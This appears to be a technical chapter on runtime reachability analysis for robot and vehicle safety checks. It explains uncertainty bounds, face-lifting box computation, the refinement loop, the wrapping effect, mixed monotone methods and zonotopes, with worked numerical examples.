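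The percentages also apply only if later runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If engineers stage hard braking to collect data, the figure describes the staged mixture and not ordinary driving. It also does not cover surfaces the robot has never driven on. The formula's guarantee weakens quickly when there is little data. In the brake study, choosing six sizes from six runs would guarantee an average coverage of only one run in seven. The study's model enclosed the two tests held back for validation, but Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need considerably more data.

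### What the starting set has to absorb

The starting set has to contain the robot's true state. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) write the estimated state as the true state plus a bounded error, $\hat{x} = x + e$. They note that one can always choose a bound large enough to contain every error during deployment, though this makes the analysis more conservative. It is hard to know beforehand how large the bound must be. In *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested a small electric car that located itself to within 20 centimetres using radio beacons and located pedestrians to within half a metre using a camera. Both figures come from testing and are not proven limits.

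Musau and colleagues located their car with a particle filter, which represents the position as a set of guesses and updates them with sensor readings. They computed reachable sets from all the guesses instead of from their average. This covers the spread of the guesses, but if they all converge on the wrong place, the true position lies outside that spread and the check is no longer sound.

The estimation error matters only at the start if the fallback is a fixed list of commands, but it enters at every step if the fallback is a feedback controller, which uses a new estimate each time. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the controller and the estimator as part of the plant, and $e$ as another disturbance that can take its worst value at any moment.

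Measurements are also out of date by the time the program uses them. Du and colleagues' test vehicle received a new position three times a second, so at 2 metres per second it could travel 67 centimetres between updates. The program can account for the delay by starting the reachable set at the moment of measurement and applying the commands the robot has received since then. This lengthens the reachtime.

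Motors and brakes respond late as well. The hydraulic unit on the brake test bench took 0.14 seconds to respond, and Lützow, Urbano and colleagues modelled this by keeping the last nine pressure values, 15 milliseconds apart, in the model's state. The car in the earlier example braked from 5 metres per second and stopped 12.5 centimetres short of a wall. A 0.14-second delay would have added 70 centimetres to its stopping distance, so a check that left out the delay would have approved a manoeuvre that ended in a crash.

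### Predicting other road users

Musau and colleagues assume that other cars keep their speed and direction, with intervals for the measured positions and velocities if necessary. This keeps the predicted region small, but the assumption can fail in ordinary traffic. Suppose two cars drive at 10 metres per second, one a metre behind the other. If the front car keeps its speed, the gap never closes and the check passes. But if the front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car brakes equally hard 0.19 seconds later (one control period plus the brake delay), the rear car needs a gap of 1.9 metres to avoid a collision.

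A designer can instead allow for every physically possible motion. If another car can accelerate by at most $a$ in any direction, its position after $t$ seconds lies within $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. With $a$ at 4 metres per second squared, this distance is 2 metres after one second and 18 metres after three. On a road with lanes 3.5 metres wide, the region soon covers the neighbouring lane, and the check would forbid almost all overtaking.

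Traffic rules can make the region smaller. A designer might assume that no car drives against the traffic, crosses a solid line or exceeds the speed limit by more than a set margin. The smaller region is much more usable than the purely physical one and still covers a car that brakes hard. It does not cover a driver who breaks the rules, so the designer has to decide which violations are common enough to include. Du and colleagues describe earlier lane-change checks on a Cadillac that considered all possible behaviours of the surrounding cars.

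The check for pedestrians works differently, because few rules limit how they move. A particle filter estimates whether a pedestrian intends to cross the vehicle's path or walk alongside it in either direction, and the check uses only the path predicted from the most probable intention. This lets the vehicle keep moving near people, but if a pedestrian walking alongside suddenly crosses, the prediction doesn't cover that movement until the filter's estimate changes.

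### Learning the model and updating the bounds

Engineers can also build the model from recorded data instead of writing it by hand. They can train a neural network on recorded motion, but the check must then propagate sets through that network. Or they can keep every linear model consistent with the data. Suppose a quantity follows $x_{k+1} = a x_k + w_k$ with $a$ unknown and $|w_k| \le 0.1$. If $x$ goes from 2 to 1.7, $a$ must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. If $x$ later goes from 1 to 0.95, $a$ must also lie between 0.85 and 1.05, which narrows the range to 0.85 to 0.9. From 2, the next value must then lie between 1.6 and 1.9.

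With many state variables, the range for $a$ becomes a set of matrices, and the program multiplies it by the reachable set at every step. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) shows that each multiplication at least doubles the number of vectors needed to describe the set, so a 20-step prediction can need more than a million vectors unless the program simplifies the set along the way.

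*Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar, 2025) updates the set of models with each new measurement while the robot runs. A forgetting factor $\lambda$ widens the set at every update so that it can follow a robot whose behaviour slowly changes. The method gives a deterministic guarantee that the true model stays in the set, assuming known bounds on the noise and on how fast the robot can change. It also needs sufficiently varied data. A car driving straight collects no information about its steering, so with $\lambda = 0.9$ and 20 updates a second, the uncertainty about steering would nearly triple in one second.

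If part of the disturbance is Gaussian, it has no finite bound, so the guarantee can only be probabilistic. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) truncates the Gaussian part at a chosen confidence level, which is about three standard deviations for four variables and 99% confidence. The method starts with a deliberately large disturbance set and shrinks it using data. This tightens the reachable sets, but there is still a small probability that the robot leaves them.

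The error bounds also need updating after a change to the robot, such as new tyres. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues require the new uncertainty set to contain a scaled copy of the old one. A scale of 1 keeps everything learned so far, a smaller scale gives the old data less weight, and a scale of 0 discards them. Until there are measurements from the changed robot, they add a margin based on engineering judgement and make no statistical claim.

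If the bounds are widened while the robot is moving, the program has to recheck the stored fallback, which passed its check under the old bounds and may fail under the new ones. The safest time to widen the bounds is therefore while the robot is standing still or in another terminal set that remains valid under the new bounds.

Engineers can also test the bounds after an experiment. In the boat experiments of *Staying on Spec* (2026), the disturbances measured in 2 of 60 trials in waves fell outside the range assumed when the reachable sets were computed. Such a disturbance does not necessarily carry the boat out of its reachable set, because those sets were built to emphasise worst-case behaviour. A robot can similarly test in every control period whether the new measurement, allowing for sensor error, lies inside its predicted set. A measurement outside the set proves that the model or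 one of its bounds is wrong, but the robot may already be in a state from which the fallback has not been checked.

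## Computing boxes that tighten until time runs out

The check on the small racing car has 25 milliseconds to compute boxes that enclose every state the car can reach in the next second. A box gives each of the car's four state variables a lowest and a highest value, so it consists of eight numbers. The program uses the equations of motion to advance a box in short steps that together cover the whole second. If time remains, it starts again with steps half as long, which usually gives smaller boxes and fewer false alarms. The algorithm, called mixed face-lifting, moves the faces of the box at each step. A face is a side of the box, where one variable has its lowest or highest value.

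### Following the faces of a box

A state can leave a box only by crossing a face, so to enclose every path that starts in the box, the program only has to bound how fast states near each face can cross it. Dang's *Vérification et synthèse des systèmes hybrides* traces this idea to Kurshan and McMillan and to Greenstreet. Kurshan and McMillan used it to turn the equations of an electrical circuit into a finite set of cubes and the possible moves between them. Greenstreet used it to push out the edges of polygons in systems with two variables. Dang and Maler's *Reachability analysis via face lifting* (1998) extended the idea to any number of variables by building every set out of boxes.

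For a face $e$, let $n_e$ be the direction pointing straight out of the box and $N(e)$ a neighbourhood, a thin layer of states around the face. The program needs the highest outward speed in that layer,

$$\hat f_e = \max_{x \in N(e)} \; n_e \cdot f(x).$$

For a box, $n_e \cdot f(x)$ is the rate of change of one variable, with a minus sign on the lower face. If every path that starts on the face stays inside $N(e)$ for $r$ seconds, each path ends at most $r \hat f_e$ beyond the face. Dang shows that a path cannot escape past a neighbouring face either, because it would have to cross that face's plane inside the face's neighbourhood, where the face's speed bound applies. So if the program moves each face out by $r \hat f_e$, the new box contains every state the system can reach in $r$ seconds.

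In the original form of face-lifting, faces only move outwards. If $\hat f_e$ is negative, the face stays where it is. This makes the error build up, as Dang shows with a system in which every state moves in the same diagonal direction. For example, if a 10-centimetre square moves right and up, each at 1 metre per second, its true reachable set is a diagonal strip. The left and bottom faces of the computed box never move, so after one second the box measures 1.1 by 1.1 metres. Its bottom right corner is then 70 centimetres from the strip, and a cone standing there would cause a false alarm.

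Mixed face-lifting moves the left and bottom faces inwards as well, because everything near them is moving that way. The box stays 10 centimetres wide and travels along the strip. To cover the time between two steps, the program takes the smallest box that contains the old and new boxes and tests it against the obstacles. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this containing box is 20 centimetres wide.

To move a face inwards, the program must also examine a layer on the inner side, at least as thick as the distance the face will move. States deeper in the box may be moving outwards, and if the program moved the face past the examined layer, one of them could end up outside the new box.

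### One step on the robot

Bak and colleagues adapted the method to a control loop in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, on the principle that quick computation matters more than controlling the error over long times. They kept a single box where Dang used unions of many boxes, and they chose the size of each step differently. Dang's formula for the longest permitted step is

$$r \le \frac{1}{L} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon L}{M}\right),$$

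where $\varepsilon$ is the thickness of the layer, $M$ the highest speed on the face and $L$ a bound on how sharply speeds change from one state to another. Since $L$ has to hold over the whole state space, one region with sharp changes shortens the steps everywhere. The real-time version instead looks at the speeds around the present box. It guesses how far each face will move, examines the speeds in a layer of that thickness, and shortens the step if the guess was too low.

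The programmer supplies a function that takes any box and returns the lowest and highest rate of change of each variable inside it. Suppose the car's speed is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second and its heading is between −0.1 and 0.2 radians, where zero means straight along the $x$ axis. The steering angle is 20 degrees, and the program is advancing by 0.1 seconds. In the simplified bicycle model, the sideways speed is $v \sin\theta$, so the function returns an upper bound of $1.1 \sin 0.2 = 0.22$ metres per second. The program therefore estimates that the upper $y$ face will move 2.2 centimetres. It estimates distances for the other seven faces in the same way and uses them all to build a neighbourhood for each face.

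The program then calls the function again on the neighbourhoods. The car is turning, so its heading could reach 0.29 radians within the step, and its sideways speed could reach $1.1 \sin 0.29 = 0.31$ metres per second. At that speed the face would leave its 2.2-centimetre layer after 70 milliseconds. No other face would leave its layer sooner, so the program advances all the faces by 70 milliseconds instead of the full 100. It tests the resulting box against the walls and cones, then begins the next step.

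The program rebuilds a neighbourhood if the guess is too far off, which means that the second speed is at least double the first, or that a face that seemed to be moving inwards is actually moving outwards. Bak and colleagues point out that rebuilding must end, because a speed with a finite bound can double only a finite number of times. Once a neighbourhood has passed these checks, its face needs at least half the desired step to cross it. A reachtime of one second with a desired step of 0.1 seconds therefore takes at most 20 steps, however bad the guesses are.

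The same method handles disturbances. If friction or an uncertain motor constant can change the acceleration, the function returns a wider range, and each face moves according to the worst value in that range.

The soundness of the check depends on this function, which the programmer writes by hand for each robot. In the example, the forward speed is $v\cos\theta$, and $\cos\theta$ is largest at heading zero, where it equals 1. A function that evaluated only the two ends of the heading range would find 0.995 and 0.980 and underestimate the maximum forward speed by half a percent. The computed box would then fall up to 5 millimetres short for every metre travelled, and the check could return "safe" for a car that touches a wall.

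### Why the program fits on a small processor

The car's program stores eight numbers for the current box and another 64 for eight neighbourhoods of eight numbers each, in total less than 600 bytes in double precision. Musau and colleagues test each box against the obstacles as soon as the program has computed it, so the program can overwrite the box in the next step. It therefore needs the same amount of memory for a reachtime of one second or ten.

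Design-time tools store far more data. Bak and colleagues cite Flow*, a tool for nonlinear systems that describes each set with high-order polynomials. For a biological model with nine variables, it produced about 300 kilobytes per step, compared with 144 bytes for a box. Dang's first implementation used boxes but stored them as grid cells in a matrix with one dimension per state variable. With 100 cells along each axis, a grid for the car's four variables would have 100 million cells.

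Musau and colleagues describe the program as a standalone C package with no recursion, no dynamic data structures and no libraries that are hard to move to another processor. Array sizes are fixed before the program runs, so it never has to request memory while the car is driving, which could fail or take an unpredictable amount of time. Without recursion, the memory for nested function calls also stays fixed. Because the program needs only arithmetic, comparisons and the sines and cosines in the car's equations, it can run on a chip for which nobody has written an optimisation solver or a geometry library. Advancing the box also takes little time, typically proportional to the number of variables.

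### Clearing an obstacle by halving the step

The effect of the step size is easiest to see on a robot that moves along a straight line towards a wall. Its position is $x$ and its speed is $v$:

$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v \in [-0.2,\, 0.2].$$

The acceleration can vary within its range at any time. The robot starts with $x$ between 0 and 0.1 metres and $v$ between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second, and the reachtime is one second. The farthest it can get is $x = 1.3$ metres, if it starts at 0.1 metres with a speed of 1.1 metres per second and accelerates as hard as possible throughout ($0.1 + 1.1 + 0.1$).

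Suppose the program takes steps of $h$ seconds. In each step the upper speed face rises by $0.2h$. For the front position face, the program has to use the highest speed in the neighbourhood, which the robot reaches only at the end of the step. In step $k$ that speed is $1.1 + 0.2kh$. With $1/h$ steps in all, the front face ends at

$$0.1 + \sum_{k=1}^{1/h} h\,(1.1 + 0.2kh) = 1.3 + 0.1h.$$

The excess of $0.1h$ arises because the program moves the front face at the final speed for the whole step, while the real robot is still speeding up. The robot cannot hit a wall at 1.32 metres, but the program needs three passes to show this.

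| Step $h$ (s) | Boxes | Farthest position (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.35 | unsafe |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.325 | unsafe |
| 0.125 | 8 | 1.3125 | safe |

With time steps of 0.5 and 0.25 seconds, the check gives a false alarm. With steps of 0.125 seconds, the computed set stops short of the wall, and the check passes after computing 14 boxes in total.

The table assumes that every step lasts exactly $h$, but the program described above would take slightly shorter steps. In its first step it would estimate the movement of the front face from a speed of 1.1 metres per second, find a speed of 1.2 in the neighbourhood, and cut the step from 0.5 to 0.46 seconds. Each pass would then end with a short extra step, and the farthest positions would match the table to within a millimetre. Musau and colleagues start with a step of a tenth of the reachtime, here 0.1 seconds. Their first pass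 would give a farthest position of about 1.31 metres, which clears the wall.

The program would need three passes to clear a wall at 1.304 metres, with steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 seconds and about 70 boxes in all. If the wall were at 1.29 metres, every pass would correctly return "unsafe", because the robot can reach it. The program can't distinguish a wall the robot can reach from one that only seems reachable because the boxes are still too large, so it keeps refining until the time budget runs out and treats anything it hasn't cleared by then as a danger.

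### The refinement loop

The program runs a complete pass with a coarse step. If no box touches an obstacle, it returns "safe". Otherwise it halves the step and runs another pass. If time runs out before any pass succeeds, it returns "unsafe".

The program can accept the first "safe" verdict because every pass over-approximates the reachable states, whatever its step size, so a "safe" verdict from any pass is a proof. An "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm, so it is worth running another pass.

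The loop, as Musau and colleagues print it in Algorithm 1 of *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, keeps running after the first "safe" result. Each pass sets the variable `safe` to true and changes it to false if the set touches an obstacle, so when time runs out, the program returns the result of the last pass. This is sound, since every pass covers the full reachtime. But continuing after a proof takes processor time from other programs, and if a later pass touched an obstacle, the program would return "unsafe" despite the proof. That should be rare, because the boxes normally shrink from pass to pass, though nothing in the pseudocode rules it out. Adding one line that returns as soon as a pass succeeds would fix both problems.

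The code that ran on the car may have behaved in the same way. Musau and colleagues report that experiments with more safe verdicts generally had longer execution times. A program that stopped at its first success would probably show the opposite pattern.

Algorithm 1 builds the whole set before comparing it with the obstacles, but the program in the shorter paper checks each box as it computes it. At the first box that touches an obstacle, the program abandons the pass and starts again at half the step. This saves nothing in the example with the wall at 1.32 metres, because the contact comes in the last box. For a cone halfway along the path, it saves about half of every failed pass, though a "safe" verdict still takes a complete pass.

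Musau and colleagues also misstate the running time of the check. They write $k = T/h$ for the number of boxes and give the running time as $O(2^k)$, reasoning that $k$ doubles whenever the step is halved. But a pass does a roughly fixed amount of work for each box, so its running time grows in proportion to $k$. The number of boxes is exponential in the number of passes, since a check that starts with ten boxes uses $10 \cdot 2^{j-1}$ on pass $j$. If the running time grew as $2^k$, going from 10 boxes to 20 would multiply it by about a thousand. Their own program estimates that each pass will take twice as long as the one before, plus a margin, which matches linear growth.

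Eight passes compute 2,550 boxes in total. The last pass computes 1,280 of them, with a step of less than a millisecond. The earlier passes together take slightly less work than the last one, so restarting from scratch each time at most doubles the work. The time per box grows with the number of obstacles and wall points it has to be compared with, but that number stays the same from pass to pass. The number of boxes therefore helps predict whether a finer pass will fit into the time budget.

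In the wall example, each halving doubled the work and halved the excess. Making the excess tiny would therefore take a lot of work, but there is little time anyway, and the first few passes remove most of the excess. The program also stops halving below a fixed step size, because rounding errors start to matter when the faces move by tiny amounts. Deciding when to stop for lack of time is harder. Lübke and Schupp (2021) point out in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* that these algorithms only become more precise as time passes, while many safety-critical systems also need an upper bound on computation time.

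### When smaller steps do not help

Halving the step removes only part of the excess. The rest comes from the shape of the box, and no step size gets rid of it. A weight that swings on a spring without friction shows the difference. In suitable units its position $x$ and velocity $y$ follow

$$\dot x = y, \qquad \dot y = -x.$$

In the $x$-$y$ plane, every state moves in a circle around the origin at one radian per second. A square of starting states rotates without changing size. After one second, the tightest upright box around the tilted square is $\cos 1 + \sin 1 \approx 1.38$ times as wide as the square.

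Face-lifting gives a much larger box. The upper $x$ face moves at the highest value of $y$ in the box and the lower $x$ face at the lowest, so the width in $x$ grows at a rate equal to the width in $y$. Likewise, the width in $y$ grows at a rate equal to the width in $x$. If both widths start at the same value $w$, they follow $\dot w = w$ and grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.72, in one second.

This is the wrapping effect. After each step the program wraps an upright box around a slightly tilted square, and the box has corners that no real state can reach. The next step moves those corners too and wraps another box around the result. After many steps, most of the box comes from earlier corners. The table shows how much wider the box is after one second than at the start. The middle columns are for the program described above, with a square centred on the origin. The last column is for an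 ideal program that finds the tightest upright box at every step.

| Desired step (s) | Steps taken | Face-lifting | Tightest box at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.38 | 2.06 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 3.05 | 2.28 |
| 0.125 | 9 | 2.89 | 2.45 |
| towards 0 | ever more | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Smaller steps help face-lifting at first, because the speeds it uses become more accurate, but its growth factor never falls below 2.72. The ideal program gets worse with smaller steps because it wraps more often. If the starting square extends 0.1 to each side of the origin, no state that starts in it ever gets farther from the origin than a corner, which is 0.141 away. The system therefore never reaches an obstacle at $x = 0.2$. But the computed boxes always extend to at least 0.27, so the check returns "unsafe" on every pass, however much time it has.

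Dang ran into an extreme form of this with a system whose states move in closed loops. The program rounded every face outwards to the next line of a fixed grid, and the computed set eventually covered the entire space. Dang got a sensible picture by rounding the faces to the nearest grid line instead, but the result was no longer an over-approximation.

For linear equations $\dot x_i = \sum_j a_{ij} x_j$, one can write down how the widths grow when the steps are very small:

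$$\dot w_i = a_{ii} w_i + \sum_{j \neq i} |a_{ij}|\, w_j.$$

The absolute values appear because the box allows each variable to take its worst value for each face, even if no single state has all of those values at once. For the spring, the formula treats the coefficients $1$ and $-1$ both as $1$. This discards the minus sign, which makes the motion a rotation and keeps the true set small. If both coefficients had been $1$, the true set would also stretch by a factor of $e$, and no box could be tighter.

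The same formula shows that the boxes can grow even when a trusted controller is stable. With enough friction or feedback, the spring equation becomes $\dot y = -x - 2y$, and every path settles at the origin. After five seconds the true set has shrunk to 7% of its starting width in $x$. The box widths, however, follow $\dot w_x = w_y$ and $\dot w_y = w_x - 2w_y$, and after five seconds the box is 9.6 times as wide as at the start. A check that a fallback returns the robot to a small region can fail because of this growth alone, even when the fallback works. The check is more likely to succeed if the robot returns quickly, before the boxes have grown much.

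The wall example avoids the problem because speed affects position but position does not affect speed. The same path determines both the front face and the upper speed face. It starts furthest forward at the highest speed and keeps accelerating, so the boxes tighten towards the exact answer.

The racing car is much closer to the wall example than to the spring. Its heading and speed determine how its position changes, but its position affects neither of them, so the error cannot feed back into itself, though some error remains. For example, a car might drive for one second at 1 metre per second with a steering angle of 20 degrees, while its heading swings from 0.4 radians on one side of the $x$ axis to 0.4 on the other. If the heading is uncertain by 0.05 radians, the farthest the car can get along the axis is 97.3 centimetres, but the boxes give 98.2 centimetres even with infinitely small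 steps. This is because they allow the car to have turned more than expected in the first half of the turn and less than expected in the second, which points it more directly along the axis in both halves. No real car does both, but the error is only 9 millimetres. This fits with Musau and colleagues' view that boxes can be a problem over long reachtimes but are ideal for short ones, because they are simple and fast.

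One remedy is to split the starting box into smaller boxes and follow each separately, as Dang suggests where speeds vary widely within a neighbourhood. Each smaller box still grows by a factor of $e$ in the spring example, but it starts narrower. Splitting the square into 16 smaller squares reduces the overall width after one second from 2.72 to 1.72 times the starting width. Halving the step four times would also take 16 times the work, but would never bring the width below 2.72. However, the number of small boxes grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each of the car's four variables into four parts gives 256 boxes, all of which the program would have to follow through the whole reachtime before it could return "safe". It often takes less computation to keep one set and describe it more accurately, either with a shape that can tilt or, as Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan do,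 with auxiliary variables that place extra limits on the box.

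## Tighter or cheaper set computations for small processors

The refinement loop recomputes the whole set on every pass and cannot shrink the boxes below the limit that wrapping imposes. Mixed monotone reachability computes a box in a single pass, while zonotopes replace the box with a shape that can tilt. Engineers can also compute sets at design time and store them, so the robot only has to look them up.

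### One simulated path for the whole box

As the steps of face-lifting get shorter, the faces of the box come to follow a differential equation. The lower face of variable $i$ moves at the lowest rate of change that $x_i$ has anywhere on that face, and the upper face moves at the highest:

$$\dot{\underline{x}}_i = \min_{\substack{y \in [\underline{x}, \overline{x}],\; y_i = \underline{x}_i \\ w \in W}} f_i(y, w), \qquad \dot{\overline{x}}_i = \max_{\substack{y \in [\underline{x}, \overline{x}],\; y_i = \overline{x}_i \\ w \in W}} f_i(y, w).$$

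Here $w$ is the disturbance and $W$ the box of its possible values. For a robot with $n$ state variables, the $2n$ equations are called the embedding system. The program starts this system at the lowest and highest corners of the starting box and simulates it once. At every moment, the two halves of its state are the corners of a box that contains every state the robot can reach at that moment. Abate, Dutreix and Coogan (2020), in *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances*, prove that this works for any system whose rates of change do not jump or vary infinitely steeply between neighbouring states, and that no other embedding system of this type gives smaller boxes.

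Engineers usually write the right-hand sides using a decomposition function $d(x, w, \hat{x}, \hat{w})$, which takes two copies of the state and the disturbance and equals $f$ when the copies are equal. Component $i$ of $d$ must not decrease when the disturbance or any state variable other than $x_i$ increases in the first copy, and it must not increase when anything increases in the second. The lower corner then has time derivative $d(\underline{x}, \underline{w}, \overline{x}, \overline{w})$, and the upper corner has time derivative $d(\overline{x}, \overline{w}, \underline{x}, \underline{w})$.

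For the weight on a spring with friction, $\dot{x} = y$ and $\dot{y} = -x - 2y$, the function is

$$d(x, y, \hat{x}, \hat{y}) = (\,y,\; -\hat{x} - 2y\,).$$

The second equation takes the position from the second copy because the position has a minus sign there. The term $-2y$ stays in the first copy because $y$ has only one value on each of its own faces. Subtracting the lower equations from the upper ones gives the same widths as infinitely small face-lifting steps, so the box again grows 9.6-fold in five seconds. Mixed monotonicity therefore removes the repeated passes but still has the wrapping effect.

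A change of coordinates can also remove the wrapping. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) shows that a linear change of variables sometimes leaves no competing terms. For this spring, replacing $y$ with $s = x + y$ gives $\dot{x} = s - x$ and $\dot{s} = -s$. Increasing one variable no longer lowers the other's rate of change, so both corners of the box follow real paths. Starting from the same square, the box is 7.4% of its original width in $x$ after five seconds, exactly the width of the true set. The new coordinates add almost no computation. But no pair of axes does this for the frictionless spring, because its states move in circles.

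### What one integration costs

Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2021), in *Safety from in-the-loop reachability for cyber-physical systems*, simulated two multirotor drones with ten state variables in total and ran the safety computation on a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer. Predicting five seconds of motion took 4.7 to 5.6 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times faster than real time. This time includes computing how the box would change if the starting state changed, which their program needs because it adjusts unsafe commands instead of replacing them. A program that only checks whether commands are safe could skip this step.

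*Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, by Llanes, Abate and Coogan, describes a later version for real drones. It computes reachable sets one second ahead for a model with eight state variables, on a Jetson TX2, the same type of computer the racing car used. The whole computation, including the adjustment of the command, most often took between 2.5 and 3.0 milliseconds.

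Checking the predicted boxes against the safe region took longer than the integration. The trusted controller's safe region is an ellipsoid, and the program confirms that a box lies inside it by testing every corner. A box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners, and the program tested them at six moments along the prediction. Each extra state variable doubles this work but adds only two equations to the embedding system. The racing car would not have this problem, because comparing a box with a wall or a cone takes only a few numbers.

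Testing a few moments is enough to show that the set enters the safe region, but not that it avoids an obstacle between them.

The simulation also introduces an error. The robot that drives towards a wall can reach 1.3 metres, and the exact solution of its embedding system gives the same distance. But the Jetson Nano program used Euler's method, which applies the speed at the start of each step to the whole step. With 10-millisecond steps, this gives 1.299 metres, so the check would return "safe" for a wall at 1.2995 metres that the robot can hit. Face-lifting makes an error of the same size in the other direction, which can only cause a false alarm. To get a sound result, a designer has to add a bound on the integration error to the box.

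The choice of decomposition function matters more for precision. The exact minimum and maximum often have closed formulas, but the number of cases in them can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Llanes and colleagues used a simpler function for the sine, $\sin u + u - \hat{u}$. For a heading between −0.1 and 0.2 radians, the sine lies between −0.10 and 0.20, but this function gives a range of −0.40 to 0.50, three times as wide. The wider bounds did little harm in their flights because each prediction started from a single measured state and the assumed disturbances were at most 0.0001 metres per second squared. With realistic wind and measurement error, the boxes would widen much faster.

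The toolbox *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) generates the bounds automatically from the code for a robot's equations. Its box accounts for the network's future corrections, so the check does not have to assume a held command. In tests on a bicycle model steered by a neural network, one box took 11 milliseconds with Euler's method on a desktop processor, a Ryzen 5 5600X, and 65 milliseconds with a more accurate integrator. Splitting the starting box into 625 parts gave tighter sets and took 4.6 seconds on the same processor, or 95 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 3070 graphics card. The toolbox does not bound rounding errors, and both desktop chips need far more power than a small robot can spare.

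The refinement loop also runs in a few milliseconds on small computers. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), a formula fitted to measurements on a Raspberry Pi gives about 3.0 milliseconds for three face-lifting iterations and 5.7 for four. Each additional iteration multiplies the time by 1.9, close to the factor of two expected from halving the step. The swarm robots have 5 milliseconds for this computation, enough for three iterations. The two methods' times are not directly comparable because the robots and reachtimes differ, but both methods can fit into a 10-millisecond control period.

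### Zonotopes

A zonotope can turn with the set it describes, because its sides may have any direction. It consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, called generators:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \alpha_i g_i \;:\; \alpha_i \in [-1, 1] \,\Big\}.$$

A box is a zonotope whose generators are parallel to the axes. In the plane, two slanted generators make a parallelogram, and three usually make a hexagon. To check whether the set reaches a wall, the program adds up how far each generator extends towards the wall, ignoring signs.

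Suppose the robot follows $x_{k+1} = A x_k + w_k$, where the disturbance $w_k$ lies in a zonotope with centre $c_w$ and generator matrix $G_w$. If the columns of $G$ are the generators of the present set, then the next set has

$$c' = Ac + c_w, \qquad G' = [\,AG \;\; G_w\,].$$

The program multiplies the centre and every generator by $A$, then appends the disturbance's generators to the list. Both operations are exact, as *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) explains.

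For the frictionless spring, $A$ is a rotation. The starting square, which extends 0.1 to each side, has generators $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$. After one second they are $(0.054, -0.084)$ and $(0.084, 0.054)$, so the set reaches $x = 0.054 + 0.084 = 0.138$. The zonotope therefore stays short of the obstacle at 0.2, which the boxes could not do. If a disturbance also changes the velocity by up to 0.01 in every 0.1-second step, the set extends to 0.18 and still does not reach the obstacle.

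To cover the time between two steps, the program encloses the old and new sets in one larger zonotope, as it does with boxes, and adds a margin because the paths curve. In this example, a margin of 0.0002 per step is enough without the disturbance.

### Why the generators must be reduced

Each step appends the disturbance's generators, so the spring's set has 12 generators after ten steps and 102 after a hundred. *Under-Approximate Reachability Analysis for a Class of Linear Systems with Inputs* (2021) calculates that storing every set takes memory that grows with the square of the number of steps. Each step also takes more computation than the last, since multiplying $p$ generators by $A$ takes $n^2 p$ multiplications.

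The lists can become very long. In *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026), CORA, a widely used MATLAB reachability toolbox, computed sets for a power-grid model with 12 state variables. The final sets had between 6,865 and 34,057 generators, and the same computation failed on two larger grids. The largest set takes 3.3 megabytes in double precision, while a box with 12 variables takes 192 bytes. The generator counts depend on the toolbox settings, including how much it shortens the lists.

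To shorten the list, a program replaces some generators with a box that contains their combined effect. *Compositional Synthesis of Decentralized Robust Set-Invariance Controllers for Large-scale Linear Systems* (2019) gives the rule that the box extends along each axis as far as the sum of the generators' absolute components. This is sound but brings wrapping back, and a program that boxed all the generators at every step would do no better than the tightest upright boxes. Girard's common method boxes only the generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis, because replacing them enlarges the set only slightly.

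Capping the number of generators makes zonotopes small enough for a robot. With the racing car's four variables and a cap of 20 generators, one set takes at most 84 numbers, and multiplying its generators by $A$ takes up to 320 multiplications. *PRREACH* (2025), a method for computing drone controllers, keeps only two generators per set, so each set is at most a parallelogram. The 2026 method for linear systems sometimes skips the list of generators and computes only how far the set extends in the directions that matter for the safety question.

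### Adding the error of a linear model

A car's equations are nonlinear, so the program linearises them around the centre of the current set and adds a set that contains the linearisation error. Near a speed of 1 metre per second and a heading of zero, the sideways speed $v \sin\theta$ is approximately $\theta$. If the speed is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second and the heading is within 0.1 radians of zero, the error is at most 0.010 metres per second. Over a 0.1-second step, this error adds a one-millimetre generator in the sideways direction. If both ranges double, the error rises to 0.041 metres per second, about four times as much, so linearisation works well only for small sets.

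The program has to bound the error over every state the robot passes through during the step, but it cannot compute those states without knowing the error. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) uses the error set from the previous step as an initial guess. The program computes the reachable set with this guess, then calculates the actual errors over that set. If the guess contains them, the result is sound. Otherwise, the program enlarges the guess and repeats.

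Zonotopes give only a small improvement for the racing car. In the earlier example of a one-second turn, the boxes extended 9 millimetres too far. A zonotope keeps the relation between the car's starting heading and its later heading, so only about 1 millimetre of linearisation error remains. The 8-millimetre gain seldom affects whether a car passes a cone. Zonotopes are more useful for longer reachtimes and for fallbacks with feedback.

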